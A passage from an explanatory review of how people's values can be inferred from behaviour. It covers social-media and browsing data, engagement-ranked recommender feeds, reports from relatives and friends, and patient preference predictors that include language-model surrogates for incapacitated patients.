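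Silva, Lo and Lim (2020), in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, got much better results from Facebook archives in Singapore. They had 125 undergraduates take the Schwartz Value Survey and grouped its ten values into five broader ones. They used a dictionary they had extended with Singaporean English to count words in categories such as family and religion, both in the students' posts and in the interests, activities and groups on their profiles. Their final model also used the circle of values. For example, if it predicted a low score on conservation, it raised its prediction for openness to change, which is on the opposite side. This model reached AUROCs of 72% to 87%, compared with 61% to 78% for a simpler model that used only the profile words.

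These impressive figures may not hold up, because the researchers had 90 word categories to choose from and only 125 people, so some categories were bound to match the students' values by luck. They kept the 15 most useful categories for each value because that number gave the best results. On the posts alone, with the same ordinary dictionary and the same kind of regression, using all the categories gave 44% to 62%, and using the selected ones gave 67% to 72%. Using fewer categories can be a real improvement when there are so few people. But if the researchers chose the categories using data from the same students they later tested the model on, that would also raise the scores artificially. Testing the finished model on new people would avoid this problem. Until someone does that, the 60% from thousands of Americans is the safer guide.

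### Why traits may leave clearer traces

Extraversion affects how many people someone calls day to day, whereas a value may affect behaviour only occasionally. Concern for nature might determine how a person votes and one journey they take each year, while the rest of the time they check the same weather site as everybody else. Kalimeri and colleagues give a similar explanation for their weak results. They add that people tend to express moral concerns and values in words, so what someone wrote in an online discussion would be better evidence than a record of their visit to the website.

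Values seem easier to detect when there is a product made for them. The study also measured moral concerns, and the model did best on purity, at 67%, where using a Bible app was one of the main clues. Loyalty to friends has no comparable app. Even a Bible app can be used for different reasons, and a theology student who has lost her faith may open it more often than a believer who knows the psalms by heart.

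Logs also rarely show what a person gave up, which matters because values scores are relative. A browsing history shows that someone spent an hour on a charity's website, but not whether they would otherwise have had dinner with a friend or been bored.

Still, the gap between traits and values could be smaller than it looks. Nobody measured the traits of Kalimeri's participants, so the comparison is between different people with different records. The logs covered a single month and contained only the names of websites, so an hour on Wikipedia looked the same whether the person was reading about coral reefs or sports cars. And the correlation of roughly 0.22 for values is close to the 0.23 to 0.25 that phone data give for every trait except extraversion. The best evidence that the gap is real comes from Youyou and colleagues, who tried to predict both traits and Schwartz values from likes.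 The scores for values were low, as Kalimeri and colleagues note.

The information that logs carry about values might come through personality traits. Openness correlates with likes at 0.43 and with self-direction at 0.52. If likes carried information about self-direction only through openness, they would correlate with it at about 0.43 × 0.52, or 0.22. A model that detected only a trait could therefore do as well as the browsing study did on values in general.

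As with diaries, a single decision can be more informative than the score. Suppose Ana's bank records show that she kept paying a conservation charity every month during a year when she cancelled her gym membership and streaming services. A formula fitted on thousands of people would give those payments a small weight among many other variables. Someone who reads the record can see that she kept paying when money was short, and can ask her why.

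## Using clicks and watch time: what recommender systems show

Facebook, YouTube and X also log what people do, and use the logs to decide what each person sees next. The programs that choose and order the posts, called recommender systems, are the largest attempt so far to learn individuals' preferences from behaviour. One advantage they have over the researchers who predicted traits from likes is that they can test a guess about Ben within seconds by showing him a video. But this only tests whether he watches it, so a recommender can keep getting better for years at predicting what Ben will watch without anyone finding out whether he is glad he watched it.

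### How a feed gets its order

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. Most platforms rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. The core of the procedure is:

1. Gather candidate posts, from accounts the person follows and from elsewhere.
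2. Predict the chance that this person will take each of several actions on each post.
3. Multiply each chance by a weight for that action, and add up the results.
4. Put the posts with the highest totals at the top.
5. Record what the person does, and use it to improve the next predictions.

In 2023 Twitter published its formula for ranking posts. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that, according to a file released with the code, a retweet counted twice as much as a like, and a reply 27 times as much as a retweet. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how two posts might have fared in Ana's feed.

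| Post | Like (weight 0.5) | Retweet (weight 1) | Reply (weight 27) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photos of a walk | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.39 |
| A stranger's insult to climate scientists | 1% | 1% | 4% | 1.10 |

The insult wins because Ana might reply to it, and these three weights treat an angry reply like a friendly one. (The full formula also weighed negative feedback heavily, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains. That would push the insult down if Ana were likely to report it.)

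In May 2026, X (formerly Twitter) still described a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Social Media Today reports that the predictions are based on the last 128 posts a person engaged with. For a heavy user, those posts may cover only a few days, which is enough to detect a passing interest but a poor basis for inferring values.

### An impulsive self and a reflective one

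Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model each user as having two selves. When Ben watches a video, his impulsive self reacts first. If the video appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*, Ben goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise his reflective self decides whether to continue.

After each video, Ben's reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Each video is worth *v* to that self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each video also takes time Ben could spend on something else, such as sleeping, which would be worth *W*.

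A visit therefore has two parts. Ben first watches the videos he wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and gains v − W from each. Then he watches the ones he can't resist, p/(1 − p) on average, and loses W on each. Altogether:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and the company tries out two changes to Ben's feed.

| Feed | q | p | Videos he wants | Videos he can't resist | Watched | Benefit |
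|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes raise the number of videos Ben watches from six to nine. One cuts his benefit by three quarters and the other nearly doubles it, but the company sees only how many videos he watched. So even a company that cared only about Ben's welfare could choose the wrong feed.

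If the feed keeps getting more gripping, Ben eventually watches ten videos per visit and gains nothing (at p = 5/6). Beyond that point, opening the app would leave him worse off. His reflective self foresees this, so he quits, and his engagement drops to zero after rising steadily. This may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Gripping content isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a case in which videos become more valuable as they become more gripping. In that case, engagement and benefit rise together at first, then diverge.

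The model treats what the reflective self wants as what the person values, which is a normative assumption. On that assumption, how often Ben comes back is better evidence about his values than how long he stays, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Real people also open apps out of habit, which weakens this inference but doesn't invalidate it.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

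*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this gap between engagement and benefit appears in real feeds. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed.

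Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, scoring the emotions each one expressed and the emotions it made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author sounds angry | +0.47 |
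| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the tweets that the engagement ranking picked only slightly more than the ones they would have seen without it. If ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.06 standard deviations would put the engagement tweet ahead in about 52 of 100 random pairings. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than no ranking, and its tweet would come out ahead in about 45 of 100. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed.

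How well clicks show what a person wants seems to depend on the subject. If Chloe keeps opening posts about knitting, she probably wants to see them, but if she keeps opening posts about a politician she can't stand, she may well want to stop seeing them.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person, using the ten tweets out of about twenty that the person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want can be as one-sided as what they click on, and someone who values tolerance may still ask for a feed full of people on their own side.

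The study is limited because it took one snapshot of each feed, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and about half the tweets available for the third feed had already been selected based on engagement. Answers to "do you want to see tweets like this?" are closer to values than clicks are, but they are still preferences about tweets, and participants were not asked the reasons for them.

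### Weighing each behaviour by its evidence

Engineers have to decide how much a reply should count as evidence of what a user values. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) worked out such weights from data on Twitter notifications. They used the "See less often" button as an anchor, assuming that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

The researchers then mapped which actions lead to which, since people have to open a tweet before they can reply to it. Starting from a probability of 50%, a statistical model used three days of data on millions of users to estimate the probability that someone valued a notification, given what they did with it.

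| What the user did | Chance that they valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it inside the app | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 6 seconds | 80% |
| Followed a link in it | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 95% |

An earlier version of the model put a click at only 32%, as if it were a sign of dislike, because people often open something to find out what it is and only then ask to see less of it. Once the model accounted for this, the figure rose to 65%. Context also mattered, since a long stay in the app was strong evidence if the notification had brought the person there (91%), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked (64%).

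The order of these behaviours is more believable than the percentages, because the researchers had to start by assuming that users valued half of the notifications chosen by the algorithm and none of those sent at random. They didn't check the results against what users said. The anchor also determines what "value" means here. If someone replies angrily because they enjoy a quarrel or can't leave one alone, and never clicks "See less often", the model will count the quarrel as valued.

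### Adding surveys to the ranking

Platforms can also survey users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already did this for single posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the person's time. Few people answer, so the companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2, which means that a prediction that someone will rate a post above average is right about 56% of the time.

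Predictions of users' interests can improve a feed even when they are often wrong. Facebook asked random users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When its old rules for guessing interests labeled a video a match, they were right 48.3% of the time, and a model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a test on over 10 million users then found 5.4% more high ratings, 6.8% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement. So a feed can improve on both what users say they like and what they engage with. But the ratings measured much the same thing the model was trained to predict, and a match with someone's interests may have little to do with their values.

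Another team at the company asked people how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the answers were better at predicting whether people returned the next day than clicks and likes, or than asking whether the video was worth their time. The question helped most with people who had left few other signals. A 14-day trial of a ranking based on it also increased return visits. Predicting return visits is useful to a company, but people can accurately predict that they will return to something they would rather give up.

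In a two-month experiment, researchers gave people an engagement feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that held back toxic posts and the most prolific posters, and surveyed them every week. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that people with the third feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. If people had valued the toxic posts they engaged with, they would probably have enjoyed the platform less with fewer of them.

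### Letting people edit their profile

Instagram now shows users a list of interests inferred from their behaviour and lets them add or remove entries. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) collected 7,261 ratings of such entries from 393 users, who rated about 88.5% of them accurate. This figure is hard to interpret because there was no baseline, and many people would also accept "music" or "food" from a list made for a stranger.

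The rejected entries are more informative. In 41% of these cases, people said they had viewed the content without being interested in it, and another 29% were passing interests. Their answers distinguished watching something from caring about it, a difference the log alone could not show.

When people added an interest, the system recommended a matching video the same day 80% of the time, on average. People liked the matching videos more often than other recommendations (11.6% against 9.9%) but spent 10% less time on them. People may ask for things they admire but watch things they enjoy, or the system may know little about a new interest and pick worse videos for it. Guo and colleagues didn't assign videos at random, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

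According to Cunningham and colleagues, only a few percent of users on most platforms ever use any control other than the follow button. They cite an internal Meta document in which 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither percentage is a good measure of how many people care about hiding like counts.

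Asking the question inside the feed helps somewhat. In *Compass* (2026), prompts between posts made people feel more reflective, while one participant in the comparison group forgot that the separate settings page existed. People also rated their time as better spent with the prompts, but the difference could have been due to chance. Interviews help more. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of more posts in feeds built from an interview about what they wanted. The interview also seemed to make them pickier, so it may have changed their preferences as well as recorded them. *Dear Algo* (2026) studies typed requests to a feed but leaves open whether the requests cause people to get more of what they asked for.

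*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that reorders a person's feed to show more posts that express the values they rated highest on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The method avoids guessing values from clicks, but it inherits the questionnaire's flaws.

### People can click only on what they see

Suppose Chloe likes cooking videos and history videos equally, and clicks on 30% of either kind. On the first day, a recommender shows her ten of each, and by chance she clicks on four cooking videos and two history videos. The next day it matches that two-to-one ratio by showing her twenty cooking videos and ten history videos. This time she clicks on 30% of each kind, which is six cooking videos and three history videos. Her totals are now ten and five, still two to one. If this continues for a month, hundreds of clicks will seem to confirm that she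 prefers cooking.

Dividing the clicks by the number of videos shown corrects for this and gives 30% for both. This requires a record of what Chloe saw as well as what she clicked. It can't help with subjects the system has never shown her. If she has never seen a video about beekeeping, her lack of clicks on the subject is missing data, like a topic that never came up in someone's messages. The usual way to test her interest is to show her a few videos at random.

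Explicit ratings have the same problem, because people mostly rate what they chose to watch. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) also cites experiments in which showing people a predicted rating pulled their own rating towards it. This makes the system's predictions look more accurate than they would if people hadn't seen them.

Chloe's tastes may also really change. After a month she knows the cooks by name, follows three of them, and clicks on half the cooking videos. The recommender correctly infers that she prefers cooking, but it helped create that preference. Chen and colleagues mention a field experiment on a film site in which recommendations changed both what people expected to like and what they watched. Milli and colleagues point out that people also tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so the algorithm partly shapes even their chronological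 feed. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model this kind of loop between a ranking and its users' behaviour, and argue that it contributes to misinformation and polarisation.

There is less evidence that feeds change what people value. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically moved broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. These experiments can't detect slower effects, or effects that reach everyone because writers change what they post. For now, a recommender's influence on what someone watches is a bigger worry for value inference than its influence on what they care about, because the log records what they watch.

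### The case for behavioural data

Recommender systems can record plenty of behaviour, but users rarely answer questions about their preferences. From March 2023 to May 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage whether they had seen a certain film and, if not, how they expected to rate it. Members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered.

Behaviour is also harder to fake than a survey answer, because watching a documentary takes an hour and claiming to love documentaries takes a second. Survey answers tend to cluster at the flattering end of the scale, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 out of 5. Some people also misuse controls, for example by reporting posts to bury an opponent's view.

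Past behaviour sometimes predicts a person's later judgments as well as the person can. Chen and colleagues studied 551 cases in which a MovieLens member forecast their rating of a film they hadn't seen, then rated it at least a day later. The members' forecasts correlated with their later ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on 33 million ratings. But when the task was to say which of two films a member would like more, the members were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better.

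The two sources also complement each other. Adding the member's forecast to all the data the machines used reduced the squared error by 26%. The forecast probably helped because members know things that ratings don't record, such as that the trailer bored them or that a friend loved the film.

But MovieLens learns from star ratings, which are deliberate judgments, so its results don't quite justify relying on clicks. Watch time might have done worse. Only about 2% of the forecasts led to a usable rating, presumably for films that people had some wish to see.

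Behaviour also becomes better evidence over time, because people's first response to a change can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe two examples. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and continued to rise. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users, removing some of the ranking terms that hold back clickbait and other low-quality posts. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

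### Which behaviours count for more

The experts at the workshop broadly agreed that longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions best predict whether people keep using a platform. Continued use isn't the same as value, but for the same reasons, an action is better evidence of a value when it took effort or sacrifice, when the person had time to think, and when the feed didn't suggest it.

| Behaviour | What makes it evidence | What else could explain it |
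|---|---|---|
| Letting the next video play | Very little, as it takes no decision | Falling asleep |
| Clicking | A moment's interest | A misleading headline |
| Watching for a long time | The person gave up time | Impulse, or nothing better to do |
| Liking or replying | Some effort | Politeness, anger, an audience |
| Saving or following | A plan for later | Good intentions |
| Clicking "See less often" | An explicit judgment | A bad mood, or too much of a good thing |
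| Searching for something unprompted | The person had it in mind already | Homework, or somebody else's problem |
| Coming back for years, or paying | Repeated sacrifice | Habit, or a forgotten subscription |

Engagement formulas can rank what people care about in reverse order. Guo and colleagues report that people on Instagram spent less time watching videos they had found by searching than videos recommended for their declared interests, and liked the searched videos only about half as often. Someone who looks up how to fix a dripping tap wants one answer and then leaves, so their short watch time can make it look as if they hardly care about the tap.

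Suppose Ben spends four minutes at lunchtime looking up how to sleep better, and three hours that night watching videos. A recommender that ranks by watch time will learn mainly from the videos. The lunchtime search is better evidence of what he values, because he was wide awake, had other things to do, and no feed had suggested the topic. Even so, he may have been searching on behalf of someone else, such as his sister.

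## Using reports from relatives, friends and carers

Ben's sister would know whether he looked up sleep advice for her. She also knows that he fell asleep at her birthday lunch, that he is on his third alarm clock, and that last spring he gave up a holiday to look after her children. His searches and messages may not include any of this. Relatives, friends and carers watch a person act for years, often where no software keeps a log, and they may know what other choices the person had. They can also mention things that the person hasn't noticed or wouldn't admit.

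They miss other things. Ben's sister has never seen him at work, and she can't tell whether he enjoys his hours on the phone or just fails to stop. She also has her own opinion about when adults should be asleep. So the equation for records needs extra terms when the record comes from somebody else:

report = process(his values, what she has seen, her own values, what she wants for him)

### What other people judge better

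Whether people judge themselves better than others judge them depends on the trait. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, the psychologist Simine Vazire (2010) proposed that two features of the trait matter. If it is hard to observe, like neuroticism, the person should judge it better, because only they have direct access to their worries. If it makes someone look good or bad, like intellect, others should judge it better, because they have less reason to fool themselves about it. To test this, she had 165 people rate themselves, had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them, and compared the ratings with behavioural tests.

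In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that for qualities such as being smart or beautiful, ratings by people close to someone corresponded to reality, while the person's own ratings had almost no relationship to it. Some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so vanity doesn't explain the result. Those close to them often gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves, but still rated the smartest people highest. For someone's mental and emotional life, Vazire advises trusting the person's own account.

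In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl also tested self-ratings and others' ratings against daily behaviour. From this work, Vazire concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. Vazire and Carlson attribute people's blind spots to missing information and motivated distortion. A log can supply missing information, such as how late Ben really falls asleep. It is less likely to correct motivated distortion, because he can explain the log away.

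Values are difficult to place in this model because they are hard to observe and people want to have the admirable ones. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire suggests that for qualities that are both internal and evaluative, such as insecurity, even friends may see little and "very close others are probably the best judge". If that applies to values, Dev's mother may be a good judge of how much he cares about other people's welfare, since he has a self-image to protect on that subject. She may be worse at judging how much he longs for adventure, because he can long for it without showing it.

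### Agreement about values

*A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared people's ratings of their own values and traits with ratings by others who knew them well. The median correlation was 0.47 for the four broad groups of Schwartz values, such as conservation and openness to change, and 0.51 for the Big Five traits, so values weren't much harder to judge than traits.

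After correction for measurement error, the medians for both were above 0.65. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-rating × reliability of other's rating)

If both reliabilities were 0.7, for example, 0.47 would become 0.67. The corrected figure estimates how well the two views would agree if the questionnaires were perfectly reliable. For one real questionnaire from Ben's sister, the uncorrected figure applies. At 0.47, if she rates him above average on conservation, there is about a 66% chance that he rates himself above average too, compared with about 57% when the inference is based on a month of browsing.

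Other studies found weaker agreement on the details. According to *Value structure and priorities*, Lee and colleagues (2009) found that people and their informants agreed about as well on two major value dimensions as on basic traits, but less well on the ten separate values than on narrow traits. In a 2016 study by McDonald and Letzring, participants thought values were more visible than traits, yet judged individual trait items more accurately than value items. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared 30 narrow traits in Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples. Agreement was highest for assertiveness (0.56) and lowest for openness to values (0.32), which is the readiness to question established values. So an informant's report is more reliable evidence that Ana puts other people and nature before success than that she puts nature before her friends.

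Like the studies of AI judges, these figures measure agreement with the person's own self-rating. One of the main reasons to ask Dev's mother is that she may correct his self-image, but such a correction wouldn't count in her favour here.

### When informants describe themselves

Suppose Chloe has to rate how much her husband cares about tradition. She isn't sure, so she assumes he is like her, which psychologists call *assumed similarity* or projection. Couples and friends tend to be alike, so she will often be right without knowing anything specific about him.

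Researchers can correct for it if the informants also rate themselves. In an invented sample of couples, wives' reports correlate with their husbands' self-ratings at 0.5, husbands' and wives' self-ratings correlate at 0.4, and wives' reports correlate with the wives' own self-ratings at 0.6. A partial correlation estimates how well the reports would match the husbands among wives who all had the same values:

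(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.4²)) ≈ 0.35

Some of the agreement between a relative's report and the person's own answers could come from projection, where the relative assumes the person shares their values. Correcting for projection can discount too much, though. A wife may say that her husband shares her faith because she has sat beside him in church for twenty years, and the correction would still discount her report. Couples who want different things are more informative, because projection gives the wrong answer for them.

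Research on medical decisions gives the clearest evidence of projection. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) found that people reported their spouse's preference wrongly 13% of the time in a scenario about cognitive impairment and 26% of the time in one about physical pain. They projected their own preferences onto their spouse whether or not the couple had discussed the subject. Marks and Arkes (2008) built a separate measure of projection to test whether surrogates replace a seriously ill patient's wishes with their own.

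A person's own wishes also affect what they recommend for strangers. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study of nearly 6,000 people in which those who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for a hypothetical 85-year-old. Respondents also considered more than what the patient wanted. Even when the patient had asked for such treatment in writing, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia.

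### Predicting a patient's wishes

When a patient can't make their own medical decisions, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. Medicine is the most demanding use of informants because they have to predict a particular choice, and a mistake can mean an unwanted death or unwanted years on life support.

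Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe their 2006 review of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. It pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In a typical scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and probably won't wake up. Patients said whether they would want doctors to restart their heart, and surrogates separately predicted the answer. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

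Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the person. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. On average, then, knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over knowing what most Americans want. Surrogates may still know something about the patient, because they could be spotting some people with unusual wishes while making mistakes about people with common ones.

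*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* shows how high agreement can hide this. In one of its scenarios, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but predicting "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18, and it was −0.02 in a scenario about joining a clinical trial.

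The evidence is mixed on whether talking about these decisions beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. A review by Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which couples who had talked were less likely to answer "don't know" but were not clearly more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reviews studies with a median agreement of 71%, includes a small study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Perhaps ordinary family conversations are too general. For example, "I don't want to be a burden" doesn't tell a relative whether the person would accept six weeks on a ventilator.

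### Training a model to be the surrogate

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their background, attitudes, experiences and wishes in hypothetical medical cases. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient wants.

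Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, want a model of the individual. Their example is S, a 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The proposed procedure is roughly:

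1. Collect S's emails, posts and health records, with any answers she gave to treatment questions or to games that forced her to make trade-offs. Her family's answers about her can be added.
2. Continue training a general language model on this material, repeating the medically relevant parts more often so that they count for more.
3. Ask the model what S would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be.

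In this set-up, the model has to weigh conflicting reports from S's husband and parents against what S wrote herself.

### Objections and replies

Some critics say that respecting a patient means basing decisions on the patient's own reasons, and that what other women of 26 want isn't one of S's reasons. The personalised version largely answers this, because it uses her own words and choices. Critics also object that a machine can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would refuse tube feeding, doctors would accept his report even if he had no idea why.

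That reply works for a wish that S expressed, but less well for one that a model infers from emails about other subjects, because her husband would be passing on a decision while the model would be guessing. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a medical ethics committee's warning that digital traces don't automatically count as an expressed wish.

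S might also have objected to anyone inferring her wishes from her posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor in advance or choose its sources. They cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first once they hear how often relatives are wrong. But relatives want to keep control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they went by the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's wishes wouldn't have helped them.

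Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma about accuracy. If S's records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, the predictor is unnecessary, and if they don't, it is unhelpful. The records might instead contain many weak clues that together indicate her wishes, though no single email states them. But it is uncertain whether a model can combine such clues into a reliable prediction about tube feeding. When the evidence is clear, a search tool that shows the family what S wrote seems better than a model that gives a verdict.

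Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are more optimistic, partly because twins built from interviews were about 85% accurate. That favourable figure comes from Park and colleagues (2024), whose interviews didn't help to predict choices made for money.

The hardest objection is that nobody can check the answer. S can't say what she wants, and if she recovered, the experience might have changed her mind. A team that tried to build a resuscitation predictor describes on a BMJ blog how it struggled to decide what the model should predict. The options included the instruction in the patient's file, what the patient would have wanted, and what patient and doctor would have agreed on. A model trained on the files would learn what hospitals write down, including their mistakes.

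Earp and colleagues accept that certainty is impossible and propose comparing methods instead. Healthy people would say what they would want in hypothetical cases, and relatives and models would each predict their answers. Where possible, researchers would also study people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover. This is a fair way to choose between a relative and a model, but both could predict hypothetical choices well and still be wrong about real ones. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

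### Tests of AI surrogates

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

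Even the demographic model beat the partners, so beating them didn't require knowing the individual. The 70.6% figure also means little without knowing how often the most common answer would have been right. To show that a patient's own records add something, a personalised predictor has to beat both the relatives and the best prediction from general information.

Language models have been tested on an easier task, predicting the choices of synthetic patients, which a computer generated from statistical patterns in real people's answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. It predicted new choices correctly 70.5% of the time when given 28 earlier ones, but only 53% of the time when given five, which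 is barely better than chance. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 study of kidney transplants, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues reported 75.5% accuracy from one earlier choice and 80.0% from five. The results show that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern of trade-offs when there is one, but real patients may choose less consistently.

The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* learns from scenarios in which people trade off longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. Its developers report 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Such agreement is most convincing when people answer before they see the system's recommendation, because a well-argued recommendation can persuade them. In October 2025, Ars Technica reported that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate, though one researcher was taking the first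 steps towards a US pilot.

### How to ask an informant

If Ben's sister is asked to rate from 1 to 6 how much he cares about his family, her answer may reflect her general impression of him or her own values. It is better to ask when she last saw him give something up for the family, what he lost by doing so and what else he could have done. She should also describe a time when he put something else first, since otherwise she may offer only the stories that fit her view of him. If she says he gave up a holiday, an AI can compare her account with his messages from that week. It should record what she saw separately from what she concluded, and note whether she was there or heard about it later.

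She should also answer the same questions about herself. If she puts family first and says that Ben does too, she could be projecting her own values onto him, but projection can't explain her saying that he doesn't.

Several informants are better than one, provided that they have seen different things. Suppose each informant's ratings correlate with the person's own at 0.47. The average of *k* informants then correlates with them at

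0.47 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

where *c* is the correlation between one informant's ratings and another's. With three informants and a *c* of 0.4, the result is 0.61. If *c* is 0.7, because all three are siblings who talk about Ben every Sunday, it is only 0.53. So it makes sense to ask a sister, a colleague and an old friend, and to ask them separately. For someone with dementia, a carer may know best what the person enjoys now, while an old friend remembers what they cared about before the illness.

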